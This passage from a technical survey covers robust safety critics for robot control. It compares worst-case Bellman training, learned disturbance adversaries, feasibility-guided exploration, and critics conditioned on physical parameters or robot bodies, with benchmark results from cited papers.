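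max over policies of min over θ of min over d₀, d₁, … of min over t of l(s_t)

Li and colleagues instead let the disturbance term also represent model error. This protects against both sources of uncertainty, but if the term includes the unknown friction, the adversary can change the road surface as freely as the wind.

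## Training against the worst parameter

A safety critic can learn a worst-case value instead of an average if each training target uses the most harmful parameter. That parameter is difficult to find, and if the search misses it, the critic stays too optimistic. If the set of plausible parameters includes one that no controller can survive, the controller may learn nothing from training on the worst case.

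### A minimum inside the training target

The robust version of the discounted safety Bellman equation adds a minimum over θ:

V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of min over θ of V(f_θ(s, a)) }

The update is still a contraction, and its solution is the discounted form of the switching value from the previous section. Apart from the effect of discounting, this solution is therefore a cautious estimate of the value when the parameter stays fixed.

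A simulator can compute this minimum directly by repeating the same action from the same state with different parameters, as SPiDR does for its variance penalty. With K parameter values θ₁ to θ_K, the target for Q(s, a) is

y = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min over k of min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(f_{θ_k}(s, a), a′) }

For the braking car, a single simulation at μ = 0.3 is enough, because the lowest friction is the worst at every state. If the engineer doesn't know which value is worst, twenty evenly spaced frictions cover the range well. But with five uncertain quantities, testing every combination of twenty values each would take 3.2 million simulations for every transition.

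Drawing the K values at random takes less computation, but the critic then still partly averages over the parameters. Suppose 1% of the parameters lead to a next state worth −1 and all the others to one worth +1. With eight draws, 92% of the targets are +1, so the critic learns a value of about 0.85. The mean target becomes negative only with 69 or more draws per transition.

Another approach picks one parameter value θ for a whole episode. The algorithm tries the current policy under several values of θ, then trains on the one with the worst outcome. This matches a road with constant friction, but the worst θ depends on the policy. At the fork from the previous section, where one side is icy and the robot can't see which, the worst θ puts the ice on the left while the robot goes left, and on the right once it has learned to go right. A parameter-blind critic trained on the selected episodes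 still averages over θ instead of taking the minimum, because choosing harder episodes only changes the weights in the average. If the selection ends up choosing each side half the time, the critic gives both directions a value of 0, although no policy can guarantee more than −1.

### Learned adversaries

When there are too many possible disturbances to list, a second network can learn to choose harmful ones. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of this kind, RARL, which treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like an extra force opposing the motion.

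At each time step, the robot's policy chooses motor commands while the adversary applies forces to selected parts of the body, such as the feet. When the policy earns a reward r, the adversary earns −r. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. The engineer sets a limit on the forces, and with a limit of zero the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task.

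"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compared its method, RARL, with ordinary training on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies for each. Even without disturbances, the best RARL policy earned more reward on two tasks, 5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot and 5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker. On the other three, the results were about equal. The RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. These tests measured reward, so they don't show whether the policies fell less often in the worst case.

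A force is also an imperfect substitute for a friction value. Suppose the simulator assumes μ = 0.6 and the real road might have μ = 0.3. To reproduce the slippery road during full braking, the adversary must push the car forwards with 0.3 times its weight. If it can also push this hard while the car is coasting, it can accelerate the car at 2.9 m/s², which a slippery road could not do. The resulting policy may be more cautious than the uncertainty about friction requires.

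*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) applies adversarial training to safety margins. One network learns a fallback policy to keep the system safe, another learns a disturbance policy to make it fail, and a critic learns the value of the game between them from a robust safety recursion like the one above. The algorithm collects data by playing the two policies against each other in simulation. In a poster, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac add that a leaderboard ranks saved versions of the policies by their results against one another.

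The test system was a race car with five state variables, few enough for a numerical solution on a grid. This let Hsu and colleagues test the learned policy against the disturbance from the numerical solution, which is a stronger opponent than a learned disturbance that might have been poorly trained. The learned policy kept the car safe in most runs but not all.

### How a weak adversary leaves the value too high

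A learned adversary chooses one θ for each state and action, whereas the robust equation takes the minimum over all of Θ. Any single choice gives a next-state value at least as high as that minimum. The value against a learned adversary is therefore never below the true switching value, by the same argument as for the averaged value in the previous section. The two are equal if the adversary has learned to choose the worst parameter for every state and action.

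In the braking example, suppose the adversary has learned to choose μ = 0.45, although 0.3 is worse. At 20 m/s and a gap of 50 m, the critic learns a value of +4.7 m, but the worst-case value is −18.0 m. A test against the same adversary would appear to confirm the critic, because the simulated car would stop with 4.7 m to spare.

*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method had no safety violations under learned worst-case disturbances on classic control tasks, while the baseline algorithms had many. This is good evidence that the method improves on the baselines, but the learned adversary may have missed disturbances that would cause violations.

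A weak controller instead lowers the learned value, because the critic's estimate then leaves out better ways of staying safe. In practice the controller, the adversary and the critic are all imperfect, so the learned value can be too high or too low.

The controller, adversary and critic all change during training. As the controller adapts to the current disturbances, the adversary finds new ones, so the critic has to estimate the value of a game while both players' policies keep changing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which RARL had trouble converging even on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control theory. *UACER* (2025) tries to stabilize training by combining several critics' estimates.

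*MAGICS* (2024) changes the training updates to account for how the critic and the two policies influence one another. It proves local convergence, meaning that training settles at a solution if it starts close enough, though a better solution may exist elsewhere. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this algorithm to train safety filters for robots that play a touchdown game against each other. Its critic receives 62 numbers describing the positions and motion of both robots, far more than a grid could handle.

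### Testing the extremes of each disturbance

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids training the controller and the adversary against each other. It applies when control inputs and disturbances add to the motion separately and in proportion to their size. For such a system in continuous time, the best control and the worst disturbance each lie at an end of their allowed range.

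The algorithm uses simulation to choose the upper or lower limit for each disturbance and control input. From a given state, it sets one disturbance to its upper limit and then to its lower limit, keeping everything else at a baseline. It compares the critic's values for the two next states and takes the limit that gives the lower value. It does the same for each control input but takes the limit that gives the higher value. With n_u control inputs and n_d disturbances, this requires 2(n_u + n_d) evaluations per state instead of one for every combination of limits. The controller and disturbance networks then learn these choices by supervised learning.

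The critic learns backwards in time from the end of a fixed horizon, where the value is known exactly because it equals the current margin l(s). After training on a block of time steps, the algorithm checks the values against simulated runs, corrects them and freezes the networks for that block, so the next block has a fixed target to learn from. The correction gives extra weight to states that the critic rates as safe but that lead to failure in simulation.

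Feng and colleagues compared the method with existing solvers on problems with up to 80 state variables. The earlier reinforcement learning method in the table is ISAACS, except for the two cars, where it is a reach-avoid method without an adversary.

| Test | State variables | Measure | New method | Earlier RL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a narrow passage | 10 | Successful runs | 99.7% | 3.5% |
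| Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | States verified as safe | 3.65% | 0% |
| Network of linked variables | 40 | Unsafe states rated safe | 2.3% | 23.3% |
| Network of linked variables | 80 | Unsafe states rated safe | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The quadrotor has to pass through an opening while keeping its speed and rotation within limits, which is impossible from most random starting states. The ISAACS critic rated about 68% of all states as safe, but its policy failed from every state tested. A weak adversary may not be the cause of this extreme over-optimism. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the weak training signal that reinforcement learning gets on this problem. Their own critic rated 3.7% of states as safe, and statistical verification confirmed almost all of these. That critic was somewhat too cautious, rejecting about a fifth of the states from which its policy succeeded.

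The 80-variable result is more informative about the size of the system than about the adversary. In the reported comparison, a solver designed for problems with only one player was about equally accurate.

They also trained a filter for a simulated race car. Its inputs include an overhead image of 128 by 128 pixels, so the critic receives more than 16,000 numbers. The disturbances in training included sideways drift and a partial loss of control authority. In 50 test runs, the filtered car had no collisions on familiar or new tracks, while the same controller without the filter crashed in about half of the runs. A small physical car with the filter then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, but without the filter it collided three times in the first lap.

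Friction doesn't strictly fit the form the method assumes. It multiplies the braking command, so its effect on the next state depends on how hard the car brakes. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting actions to the ends of their ranges doesn't give the exact optimum in discrete time, and that tasks such as manipulating objects need finer control.

### Parameters that no policy survives

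Worst-case training is useful only if some policy can keep the system safe under the worst parameter. Suppose a policy scores −1 if the system fails and 0 if it stays safe. If one parameter in Θ causes a failure under every policy, then every policy's worst score over Θ is −1, and training gives no advantage to a policy that keeps the system safe under all the other parameters.

A signed margin preserves some differences between failures. A car that can't avoid an obstacle on ice can still hit it more slowly, and a critic can record the smaller overshoot. But the training effort then goes into softening a crash on a surface where the crash is unavoidable, instead of preventing crashes on the other surfaces.

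Lanier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The adversary chooses which cabinet the bowl is in. Because the robot loses points for a failed attempt, an adversary that always chooses the locked cabinet teaches it never to try, even though in real use the bowl would always be in one of the other two.

Their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), penalizes the adversary for impossible choices. It calls a parameter feasible if some policy can earn an average return of at least λ under it. The policy's score in the game against the adversary becomes

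U′(π, θ) = C if θ is infeasible, and U(π, θ) otherwise

where U is the expected return and C is a large positive number. The adversary tries to make the score as low as possible, so it avoids infeasible parameters. In the bowl example, it now chooses the unlocked cabinet that is harder to reach, and the robot learns to attempt the task every time.

Lanier and colleagues tested FARR in a small grid world surrounded by lava, where the adversary hides a goal that the agent must find. The agent loses one point per step until it finds the goal and 15 points if it enters the lava. With ordinary worst-case training, the adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to enter the lava immediately to avoid losing points on extra steps. Domain randomization taught the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava. With FARR, the agent learned to search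 the safe squares.

On three simulated robots pushed by random forces, FARR also had the best worst-case results overall among feasible parameters, although domain randomization did well at one of the thresholds. The drawback is that deciding which parameters are feasible takes extra computation, because FARR trains a separate policy for every parameter it considers. It finds those parameters by random search. A difficult parameter may also look infeasible just because its separate policy needed more training or practice on easier cases.

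### Searching for the largest feasible set

So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, make the feasible set itself part of what the algorithm has to find. Their method is called Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE). In their formulation, θ can set the starting state and the definition of failure as well as the dynamics. Let J(π, θ) be 0 if policy π keeps the system safe under θ and −1 if it doesn't. The objective is then

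maximize |Θ′| over subsets Θ′ of Θ, subject to max over π of min over θ in Θ′ of J(π, θ) = 0

In words, the algorithm looks for the largest set of parameters that one policy can handle without a single failure.

The policy receives θ as an input, so it can behave differently for each parameter, and the largest set is the set of all feasible parameters, Θ*. Without this input, there might be several largest sets. At the fork, for example, each position of the ice is feasible, but no single policy can handle both without receiving θ.

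**Learning which parameters are feasible.** Since the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that a parameter is feasible, at least for the length of the run, which was 1,000 steps in most of the experiments. A failed run proves much less, because a better policy might have succeeded. FGE therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of two kinds of data. A share α of the examples comes from a list of parameters that some earlier policy handled safely, all with the label "feasible". The rest comes from recent runs, labelled by whether the current policy stayed safe. The ideal classifier's output is

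q(θ) = [α d(θ) + (1−α) p_π(θ) ρ(θ)] / [α d(θ) + (1−α) ρ(θ)]

Here d is the density of parameters on the safe list, ρ is their density in the recent runs, and p_π is the probability that the current policy is safe under θ. FGE treats a parameter as feasible if q is at least 0.5.

For an infeasible parameter, d and p_π are both zero, so q is zero and, in principle, the classifier never accepts it. The current policy may also forget how to handle a parameter on the safe list. With α = 0.5 and equal densities in the list and in recent runs, q is then exactly 0.5, so the parameter still counts as feasible. If recent runs contain it three times as densely as the list does, q falls to 0.25 and the classifier rejects it. A larger α protects against such errors. A feasible parameter that no policy has solved yet also gets a value of zero, so the classifier can't distinguish it from an infeasible one.

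**Choosing what to practise.** FGE draws the parameters for new episodes from three distributions:

- 2% come from the base distribution, which the engineer chose.
- 88% come from the exploration distribution, which is the base distribution restricted to parameters that the classifier currently marks as infeasible.
- 10% come from a rehearsal buffer of solved parameters that proved difficult for a later policy.

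When a policy succeeds on a new parameter, FGE adds that parameter to the safe list, and exploration gradually shifts to others. A second classifier predicts how likely the current policy is to stay safe under each θ. In each round, FGE adds the known feasible parameter with the lowest predicted probability to the rehearsal buffer.

Rehearsal resembles a game in which an adversary picks the worst feasible θ and the policy improves against all the parameters picked so far. At a saddle point of such a game, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Simple updates can fail to find one, as So and colleagues show with the game max over π of min over θ of πθ, where both numbers lie between −1 and 1. The saddle point is at π = θ = 0, but if both sides keep following their own gradients, they circle around it. Updating π against the average of all past choices of θ removes the cycling.

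Their proof uses regret, R_T. This is the amount by which the policies used over T rounds did worse, in total, than the best single policy would have done against the same parameters. Let the bar denote an average over the rounds, and let F = −J be the failure score. Then

max over θ of F(π̄, θ) − min over π of F(π, θ̄) ≤ R_T / T

Under the assumptions of the proof, R_T grows no faster than √T, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Training for a hundred times as many rounds reduces the upper bound on the gap to a tenth.

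The convergence proof's assumptions don't hold for FGE. The failure score would have to be convex in the policy and concave in θ, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a crash, so it is neither. The adversary would have to find the exact worst parameter, but FGE searches a random sample with a learned classifier. The proof also applies to the average policy and assumes a fixed feasible set, while FGE's estimate of that set changes during training. A convergence proof for the real algorithm remains an open problem, as So and colleagues acknowledge. In a small numerical example that violated the assumptions, the updates still converged in every run, and they converged faster when the search for the worst θ was more accurate.

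### What the FGE benchmarks measured

The main benchmark has five tasks, and two more use camera-like images. The table describes most of them.

| Task | Failure | What θ sets |
|---|---|---|
| Falling point | Hitting an obstacle | Starting position |
| Car on a two-lane circular track | Colliding with either of two other cars | Speeds of the other cars |
| Hopping robot | Falling, or touching a platform with anything but the foot | Starting position |
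| Running robot | Raising or lowering its head too far | Force on a moving platform |
| Lunar lander with image input | Colliding, leaving the screen or running out of fuel | Starting position, and in one version also the landing pad and obstacles |

The remaining task is formation flying with a 36-variable aircraft simulation. The parameters in the table are mostly starting conditions and features of the surroundings, not hidden quantities such as the friction under a robot's feet.

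A method's safety rate is the share of feasible parameters under which its policy stays safe. So and colleagues count a parameter as feasible if any method solved it in any run, because the true feasible set is unknown. Among the feasible parameters that domain randomization never solved, coverage gain is the share that another method solves. Among those that domain randomization solved at least once, coverage loss is the share that the other method fails to solve.

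FGE had the highest safety rate and covered over 50% more of the difficult parameters than the best existing method. It also had the highest safety rates on the two image-based tasks. Parameters that no method solves don't count as feasible, so the definition favours whichever method solves the most cases that the others miss. On every main task except the falling point, FGE solved nearly all the parameters that only one method solved. Its near-perfect rates therefore don't mean that it found almost all of the true feasible set, but its advantage over the other methods is real.

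The comparison also included a version of RARL whose adversary picks θ once, at the start of each episode. It had the second-best coverage gain on three of the five main tasks but the worst coverage loss against domain randomization on all five, which So and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The adversary helped the policy learn difficult cases that random sampling had missed, but the policy failed in easier ones.

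On the circular track, removing exploration from FGE sharply reduced coverage. Without rehearsal, the policy gained slightly less on difficult parameters and lost more of the easy ones, and training on the falling-point task became unstable. Replacing the classifier with a model of the density of safe parameters also reduced coverage. The choice of α mattered less, since every value tested on the track beat the best earlier method. Domain randomization improved only a little when given a standard reward for visiting unfamiliar states.

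### Rare parameters and a policy that sees them

The policies in these experiments received θ, so hidden parameters can't explain why domain randomization missed so many feasible cases. With enough data and a large enough network, a policy trained on the average could learn the best behaviour for each θ. But with limited training, it trains too little on rare and difficult conditions.

In the falling-point task, the base distribution puts 90% of episodes in an easy region, 9.99% in an impossible one and only 0.01% in a region that is difficult but feasible. Ordinary training therefore practises the difficult case once in 10,000 episodes. Once FGE has learned the easy region, exploration draws only from the other two, which raises the difficult region's share to about 0.09% of all episodes, nine times its original share. Most of the remaining episodes go to the impossible region because feasibility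 isn't known in advance. After the first success, rehearsal can add more practice.

A policy learns harder cases more slowly even when all cases are equally common. In the chains of decisions analysed by So and colleagues, one wrong action ends the episode in failure. Longer chains make the estimated direction of improvement noisier, so if every chain gets the same number of episodes, the policy improves most slowly on the longest one. Giving noisier chains more episodes evens out the progress.

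A critic that receives θ can also misjudge states under rare parameters. Suppose 0.01% of the training data come from a parameter that leads to failure, where the correct value is −1, and the critic assigns these states +1. This mistake adds only 0.0004 to its mean squared error, so a small improvement on common parameters can reduce the loss more than correcting it would. A parameter-blind critic has this problem and also averages over parameters. More data can eventually correct errors caused by too few examples, but not those caused by averaging.

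### Checks on the trained networks

Worst-case training doesn't prove that the resulting filter is safe. Li and colleagues show that exact updates in their reinforcement learning method converge to the largest set of states that a controller can keep safe against every allowed disturbance, but neural networks only approximate those updates. In later work on predictive filters, Li and colleagues point out that learned policies and filters often have a nonzero failure rate, and add a check that runs while the system operates.

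ISAACS uses such a check too. Before allowing a proposed action, the filter simulates taking that action and then following the learned fallback policy. It calculates a set containing every state that the allowed disturbances could produce. If none of these states is in the failure set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the system continues with the last fallback plan that passed the check. An error in the learned critic can't make this filter accept an unsafe action, because the decision depends on the calculated set.

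In tests with the worst disturbance from the numerical solution, this filter had no violations, while the learned model alone had some. The filter was moderately more cautious than the exact solution because it rejects an action whenever its own fallback policy can't guarantee safety, even if a better policy could. It also needs a model that gives reliable limits on the possible states, and enough computing power to calculate those limits during operation.

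Feng and colleagues instead test the critic before use by simulating many randomly chosen states. They can then be almost certain that at most 1% of the states they count as verified lead to a violation. The critic can still be wrong about a particular verified state, because the 1% limit applies to the set as a whole.

Both kinds of check cover only the disturbances that the engineer allowed for. Allowing for lower friction covers more roads, but the car then has to brake earlier on all of them, including dry asphalt.

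## Critics that take the parameter as an input

A critic that receives the friction coefficient μ can give the braking car a separate value for each road surface instead of one average. With the correct μ, a last-resort filter on a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at a gap of 22.7 m for μ = 0.9, 34.0 m for μ = 0.6 and 68.0 m for μ = 0.3, so the car stops just in time on each surface.

### The parameter as part of the state

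The construction treats θ as an extra state variable that never changes during a run:

s′ = f_θ(s, a), θ′ = θ

The pair (s, θ) and the action fully determine the next pair, so the discounted safety Bellman equation applies as it stands:

V(s, θ) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f_θ(s, a), θ) }

These are the same separate recursions as before, one for each θ, but a single network now stores all their solutions.

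Every transition recorded at the input (s, a, θ) comes from the simulator with parameter θ, so the average disappears in two lines, where φ runs over all the parameters in the data:

w(φ|s, a, θ) = 1 if φ = θ, and 0 otherwise

Σ_φ w(φ|s, a, θ) y_φ = y_θ

In the earlier example, the targets 4 and 10 now belong to different inputs, so the smallest possible squared error falls from 9 to 0.

The correct values also no longer depend on the training distribution. Two critics trained with different p(θ) and different exploration policies converge to the same values, provided that both training runs try every combination of state, action and parameter often enough. An engineer can therefore sample hard parameters more often, as FGE does, without changing the correct values.

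### Parameters in training only, or at deployment too

The simulator has the exact θ, but the real machine usually doesn't. Many robotics projects therefore give θ to the critic during training and withhold it from the policy. This arrangement, called asymmetric actor-critic, goes back to *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). In *Twisting Lids Off with Two Hands* (2024), for example, the critic receives the random factors that scale an object's mass, friction and shape, but the policy does not.

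Such a critic evaluates the blind policy π separately for each parameter:

Q^π(s, θ, a) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), Q^π(s′, θ, π(s′)) }, where s′ = f_θ(s, a)

If the policy also receives θ, it can choose a different action for each parameter, and the recursion takes a maximum instead:

Q(s, θ, a) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, θ, a′) }

At the fork where one side is icy, a blind policy that goes left has a value of +1 when the ice is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. An informed policy, which receives θ, has a value of +1 in both cases. If discounting is negligible, the two critics bound V_fixed between the blind policy's lowest value over all θ and the informed policy's lowest value, which is V_known. At the fork, these bounds are −1 and +1.

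Giving θ to the critic alone doesn't remove the average from the policy's objective. A blind policy has to use the same action for all parameters, and standard training moves it towards the action with the highest mean value over the θ in the data. Since the ice is on the right in 90% of episodes, the policy still learns to go left. The critic correctly gives going left a value of −1 in the other 10%, but those episodes have too little weight to change the policy.

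The benefit is a more accurate critic. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* compares error bounds for critics with and without the hidden state, assuming summed rewards and critics that are linear in their inputs' features. Both bounds contain a term proportional to K^(−1/4), where K is the number of updates, and two terms that come from the limited features and from how training samples states. The bound for the critic without the hidden state has a fourth term, which measures how much information about the hidden state the policy's memory has lost. More updates don't reduce this term, but giving the critic the hidden state removes it. The analysis also shows that the policy may fit that critic's estimates less closely, because they depend on the hidden state, which the policy can't observe.

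If the policy has a memory, the critic needs more than the state and θ. When the ice is on the left, a robot at the fork is safe if it remembers the result of a probe, but may be unsafe if it doesn't. A critic that receives only the robot's position and θ averages these two cases. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) repeats an earlier finding that the original state-only critic gives a biased estimate of the value needed to update the policy. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which the critic can receive any extra signal that depends on the state, such as friction alone, without biasing those updates.

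A last-resort filter needs its critic while the machine is running, so the critic can take θ as an input only if θ is available at deployment. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, avoid this problem by making the filter a policy, which adds a correction δ to each of a robot hand's actions to keep the hand from dropping an object. During training, the filter's critic receives noise-free positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator, but only the filter's policy runs on the real hand. The task policy has its own critic, which also receives the fingertip friction. The researchers withhold friction from the task policy in case it exploits that information and learns undesired behaviour.

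Chuang and colleagues tested the hand on the same 1,200 goals with and without the filter, using motion capture to track the object. The filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. The filter's policy and critic both take a weight w as an input. At each step before a drop, the filter receives a reward of 1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/16), so a larger w makes it intervene less. The engineer chooses w at deployment, so it needs no estimate. A policy that depends on a hidden physical parameter does need one, and *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) points out that it has to come from identification during operation.

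### Parameter-conditioned reachable sets

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, brought the augmented state to neural reachability. They built on DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the differential equation for the reachability value. In continuous time, with a finite horizon that ends at T, the equation is

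min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V = l at time T

H = max over a of min over d of ∇V · f(s, a, d)

Here d is an adversarial disturbance and ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. Adding θ to the state adds no term to H, because the slope of V with respect to θ is multiplied by θ's rate of change, which is zero.

The method draws random combinations of state, time and θ, and the loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation and the condition at time T. It doesn't learn from rewards or simulated episodes. Without episodes there are no data shares w, so the average over hidden parameters never arises. But the engineer needs the equations of motion and a way to calculate H.

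The main example is a pursuit between two vehicles that both move at 0.75 m/s. Three state variables describe their relative position and heading, and the vehicles collide if they come within 0.25 m of each other. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 rad/s and the evader at up to 4 + θ rad/s, so θ describes how manoeuvrable the evader is. As θ falls from 1.5 to −1.5, the learned set of states from which the pursuer can force a collision grows, as expected, since a less manoeuvrable evader is easier to hit.

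Training started with 20,000 iterations on the final condition alone. Over the next 100,000, the algorithm enforced the differential equation over a time horizon that gradually extended backwards from T. Training took 75 minutes in total on one graphics card, and Borquez and colleagues report that training time was little different with a fixed parameter. A grid, by contrast, would need twenty times as many points for a parameter with twenty values. The largest example Borquez and colleagues give has nine state variables and three parameters.

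One simulation compares an adapted controller with a nominal one during an engine failure. The evader is heading north with a turning limit of 5 rad/s when the failure halves it to 2.5 rad/s, and a repair later restores it. The adapted controller switches to the value for θ = −1.5 as soon as the engine fails. According to that value, the evader is already in a state from which the pursuer can force a collision, so the controller immediately starts evading. When the repair comes, the evader is just outside the unsafe set for its normal turning limit, and it narrowly escapes. The nominal controller keeps using the value for 5 rad/s, continues north for too long and collides.

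This is a single simulated scenario in which the controller receives the new limit immediately, and the evader needed the repair to escape. Each value V(s, θ) is defined for a constant θ, so the critic for the healthy engine gives no advance protection against a failure. A controller that must survive a failure at any moment needs the switching value, or a version of it that limits when and how θ can change.

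### Errors that remain

Conditioning removes the error due to averaging, but the network still has to estimate values for parameters absent from its training data. Suppose a critic for the braking car has learned the correct values of +9.2 m at μ = 0.5 and +27.3 m at μ = 0.9, and follows a straight line through them. Between the two frictions, the line lies below the true curve, so the critic is too cautious. Outside that range, it is too optimistic. At μ = 0.3, the line gives +0.2 m, but the car would overshoot by 18.0 m. A neural network need not follow a straight line, and its errors can have either sign. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) cites the generally poor extrapolation of learning methods as a reason to choose training ranges that include conditions close to the real robot's.

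In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained critics for a simulated car with the discounted safety Bellman equation. The extra input was the location of a forbidden area, so the experiment tests conditioning on the constraint, not on the dynamics. A critic trained for one fixed area rated 3% of unsafe states as safe, and one that received the area's position rated 5% as safe, so the flexibility added little error. In a version that works from camera images, the error was 8%. It rose to 22% when the critic was trained with only nine example areas and the filter used the nearest of the nine at run time.

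Training data are scarcest where several parameters are extreme at once. If five parameters vary independently and uniformly, only about one episode in 100,000 has all five in the most dangerous tenth of their ranges. The critic may therefore be least reliable where its accuracy matters most, such as for a heavy car with weak brakes on ice.

In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) conditioned a value function on the obstacles around a car. One of their baselines was a retrained version of Borquez and colleagues' method that satisfies the final condition exactly. It had no false-safe states (unsafe states rated safe) in three settings with a single obstacle, but it had some in all six settings with several obstacles. Cars that started in states this baseline rated safe and followed its safety policy collided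 in up to 0.6% of runs.

Jang and Xiao also give a reason to expect this kind of training to produce optimistic values. For problems without a disturbance, they prove that a continuous function with bounded slopes is never below the true value if it satisfies the equation almost everywhere and meets the final condition. The function can be above the true value if it has the wrong kind of kink, because the equation doesn't constrain it there.

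The method therefore trains the network with an inequality. The network outputs its estimate as the current margin minus a non-negative amount, so the estimate can't exceed the margin except by a small smoothing error. Training raises the estimate as far as possible, while a penalty discourages it from falling faster along the best available motion than the horizon allows. If the inequality holds throughout the set claimed to be safe, every state in that set is safe. The algorithm also searches for the configurations that violate the inequality most and trains on them again.

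In the same nine settings, Jang and Xiao's method had no false-safe states or collisions, and it classified at least 96.7% of the truly safe states as safe. For a simulated quadrotor in dense obstacles, it classified only 79% of a reference set of safe states as safe and collided in 0.16% of runs. The retrained baseline classified 99% of that set as safe and collided in 0.60% of runs. Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee, because the trained network may violate the inequality somewhere.

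A critic that takes θ as an input still averages over any uncertainty that θ leaves out. Suppose the braking critic receives μ but not the brake delay, which is zero in 90% of episodes and one second in the rest. At μ = 0.6, the car stops with 16.0 m to spare without the delay and overshoots by 4.0 m with it. The average over whole episodes is +14.0 m, so the critic rates the state as safe.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that parameter-conditioned methods adapt only to a few parameters chosen in advance. An adversarial disturbance can account for some of the variation those parameters miss. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) combines both approaches for a full-size car by conditioning on friction and the allowed strength of a disturbance.

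### One critic for several robot bodies

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested conditioning under a much larger change in dynamics, from one robot body to another. Two arms can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows move differently, so the same gripper command can be safe for one robot and cause a collision for another. Unlike friction, the body is known at deployment, because a description file lists the robot's links and joints.

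The critic receives a list with one entry for each moving link. Each entry contains the link's position, orientation and speed, its place in the chain from shoulder to gripper, and which arm it belongs to. HoloBrain-0, a pretrained robot model that stays fixed during training, adds information about the arm's structure and the scene in front of the cameras. The critic also uses the distance and direction from each link to each part of the scene. It scores every link and combines the scores with a smooth minimum. Because the list can have any length, the same critic works for arms with six or seven joints. Training uses the discounted safety Bellman target, and the filter tests each proposed action.

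Tabbara and colleagues tested the CrossSafe filter on five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. They put a box in the path of a planner that did not account for it. They trained five versions of the filter, each on four of the robots, and tested every version on all five. Without a filter, the robots hit the box in 64.1% of episodes. With CrossSafe, the rate was 39.8% for robots in the training set and 49.8% for robots left out of it. The table shows the collision rates for each robot.

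| Robot | No filter | Body in training set | Body left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |

Piper is the clearest failure. The filter reduced Piper's collisions by more than two fifths when Piper was in the training set, but made them more frequent when it was left out, improving only one of the five tasks. The critic had the correct description of Piper's body, so the error came from generalizing to a new body. Four training bodies are very few for an input as complex as a robot's shape.

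The results for the other robots are harder to interpret. UR5-WSG and ARX-X5 collided less often when they were left out of training, which suggests that differences between training runs account for part of the variation. Aloha-AgileX had a low collision rate of 13.3%, but it completed only 2% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 24% without it. Across all the robots, task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% for robots in the training set and to 29.4% for robots left out of it.

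Many collisions still occurred with the filter, even for familiar bodies. One possible cause is that discounting makes the critic optimistic. With γ = 0.9 and 25 control steps per second, its effective horizon is only 0.4 seconds.

Tabbara and colleagues also trained a specialist filter for each robot. On their own robots, the specialists had an average collision rate of 37.6%, slightly lower than the shared filters' 39.8%. On other robots, the specialists' rate was 54.4%, compared with 49.8% for the shared filters, so training on four robots instead of one helped somewhat with new ones.

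The comparisons between designs are less conclusive. The filter X-VLA-Safe, which uses a different pretrained model and receives no information about individual links, had a collision rate of 53.8% on new bodies and completed only 16.7% of tasks. Three other variants of CrossSafe omitted the added link features, the use of distance and direction, or both. Their collision rates on new bodies were between 49.7% and 53.4%, but the rates varied much more among the five versions of each design. The full design had a clearer advantage on Franka-Panda, the only robot with seven joints per arm. When training left this robot out, the full design reduced the robot's collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4%, while the three variants raised it to between 66.4% and 79.2%.

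## When the parameter has to be estimated

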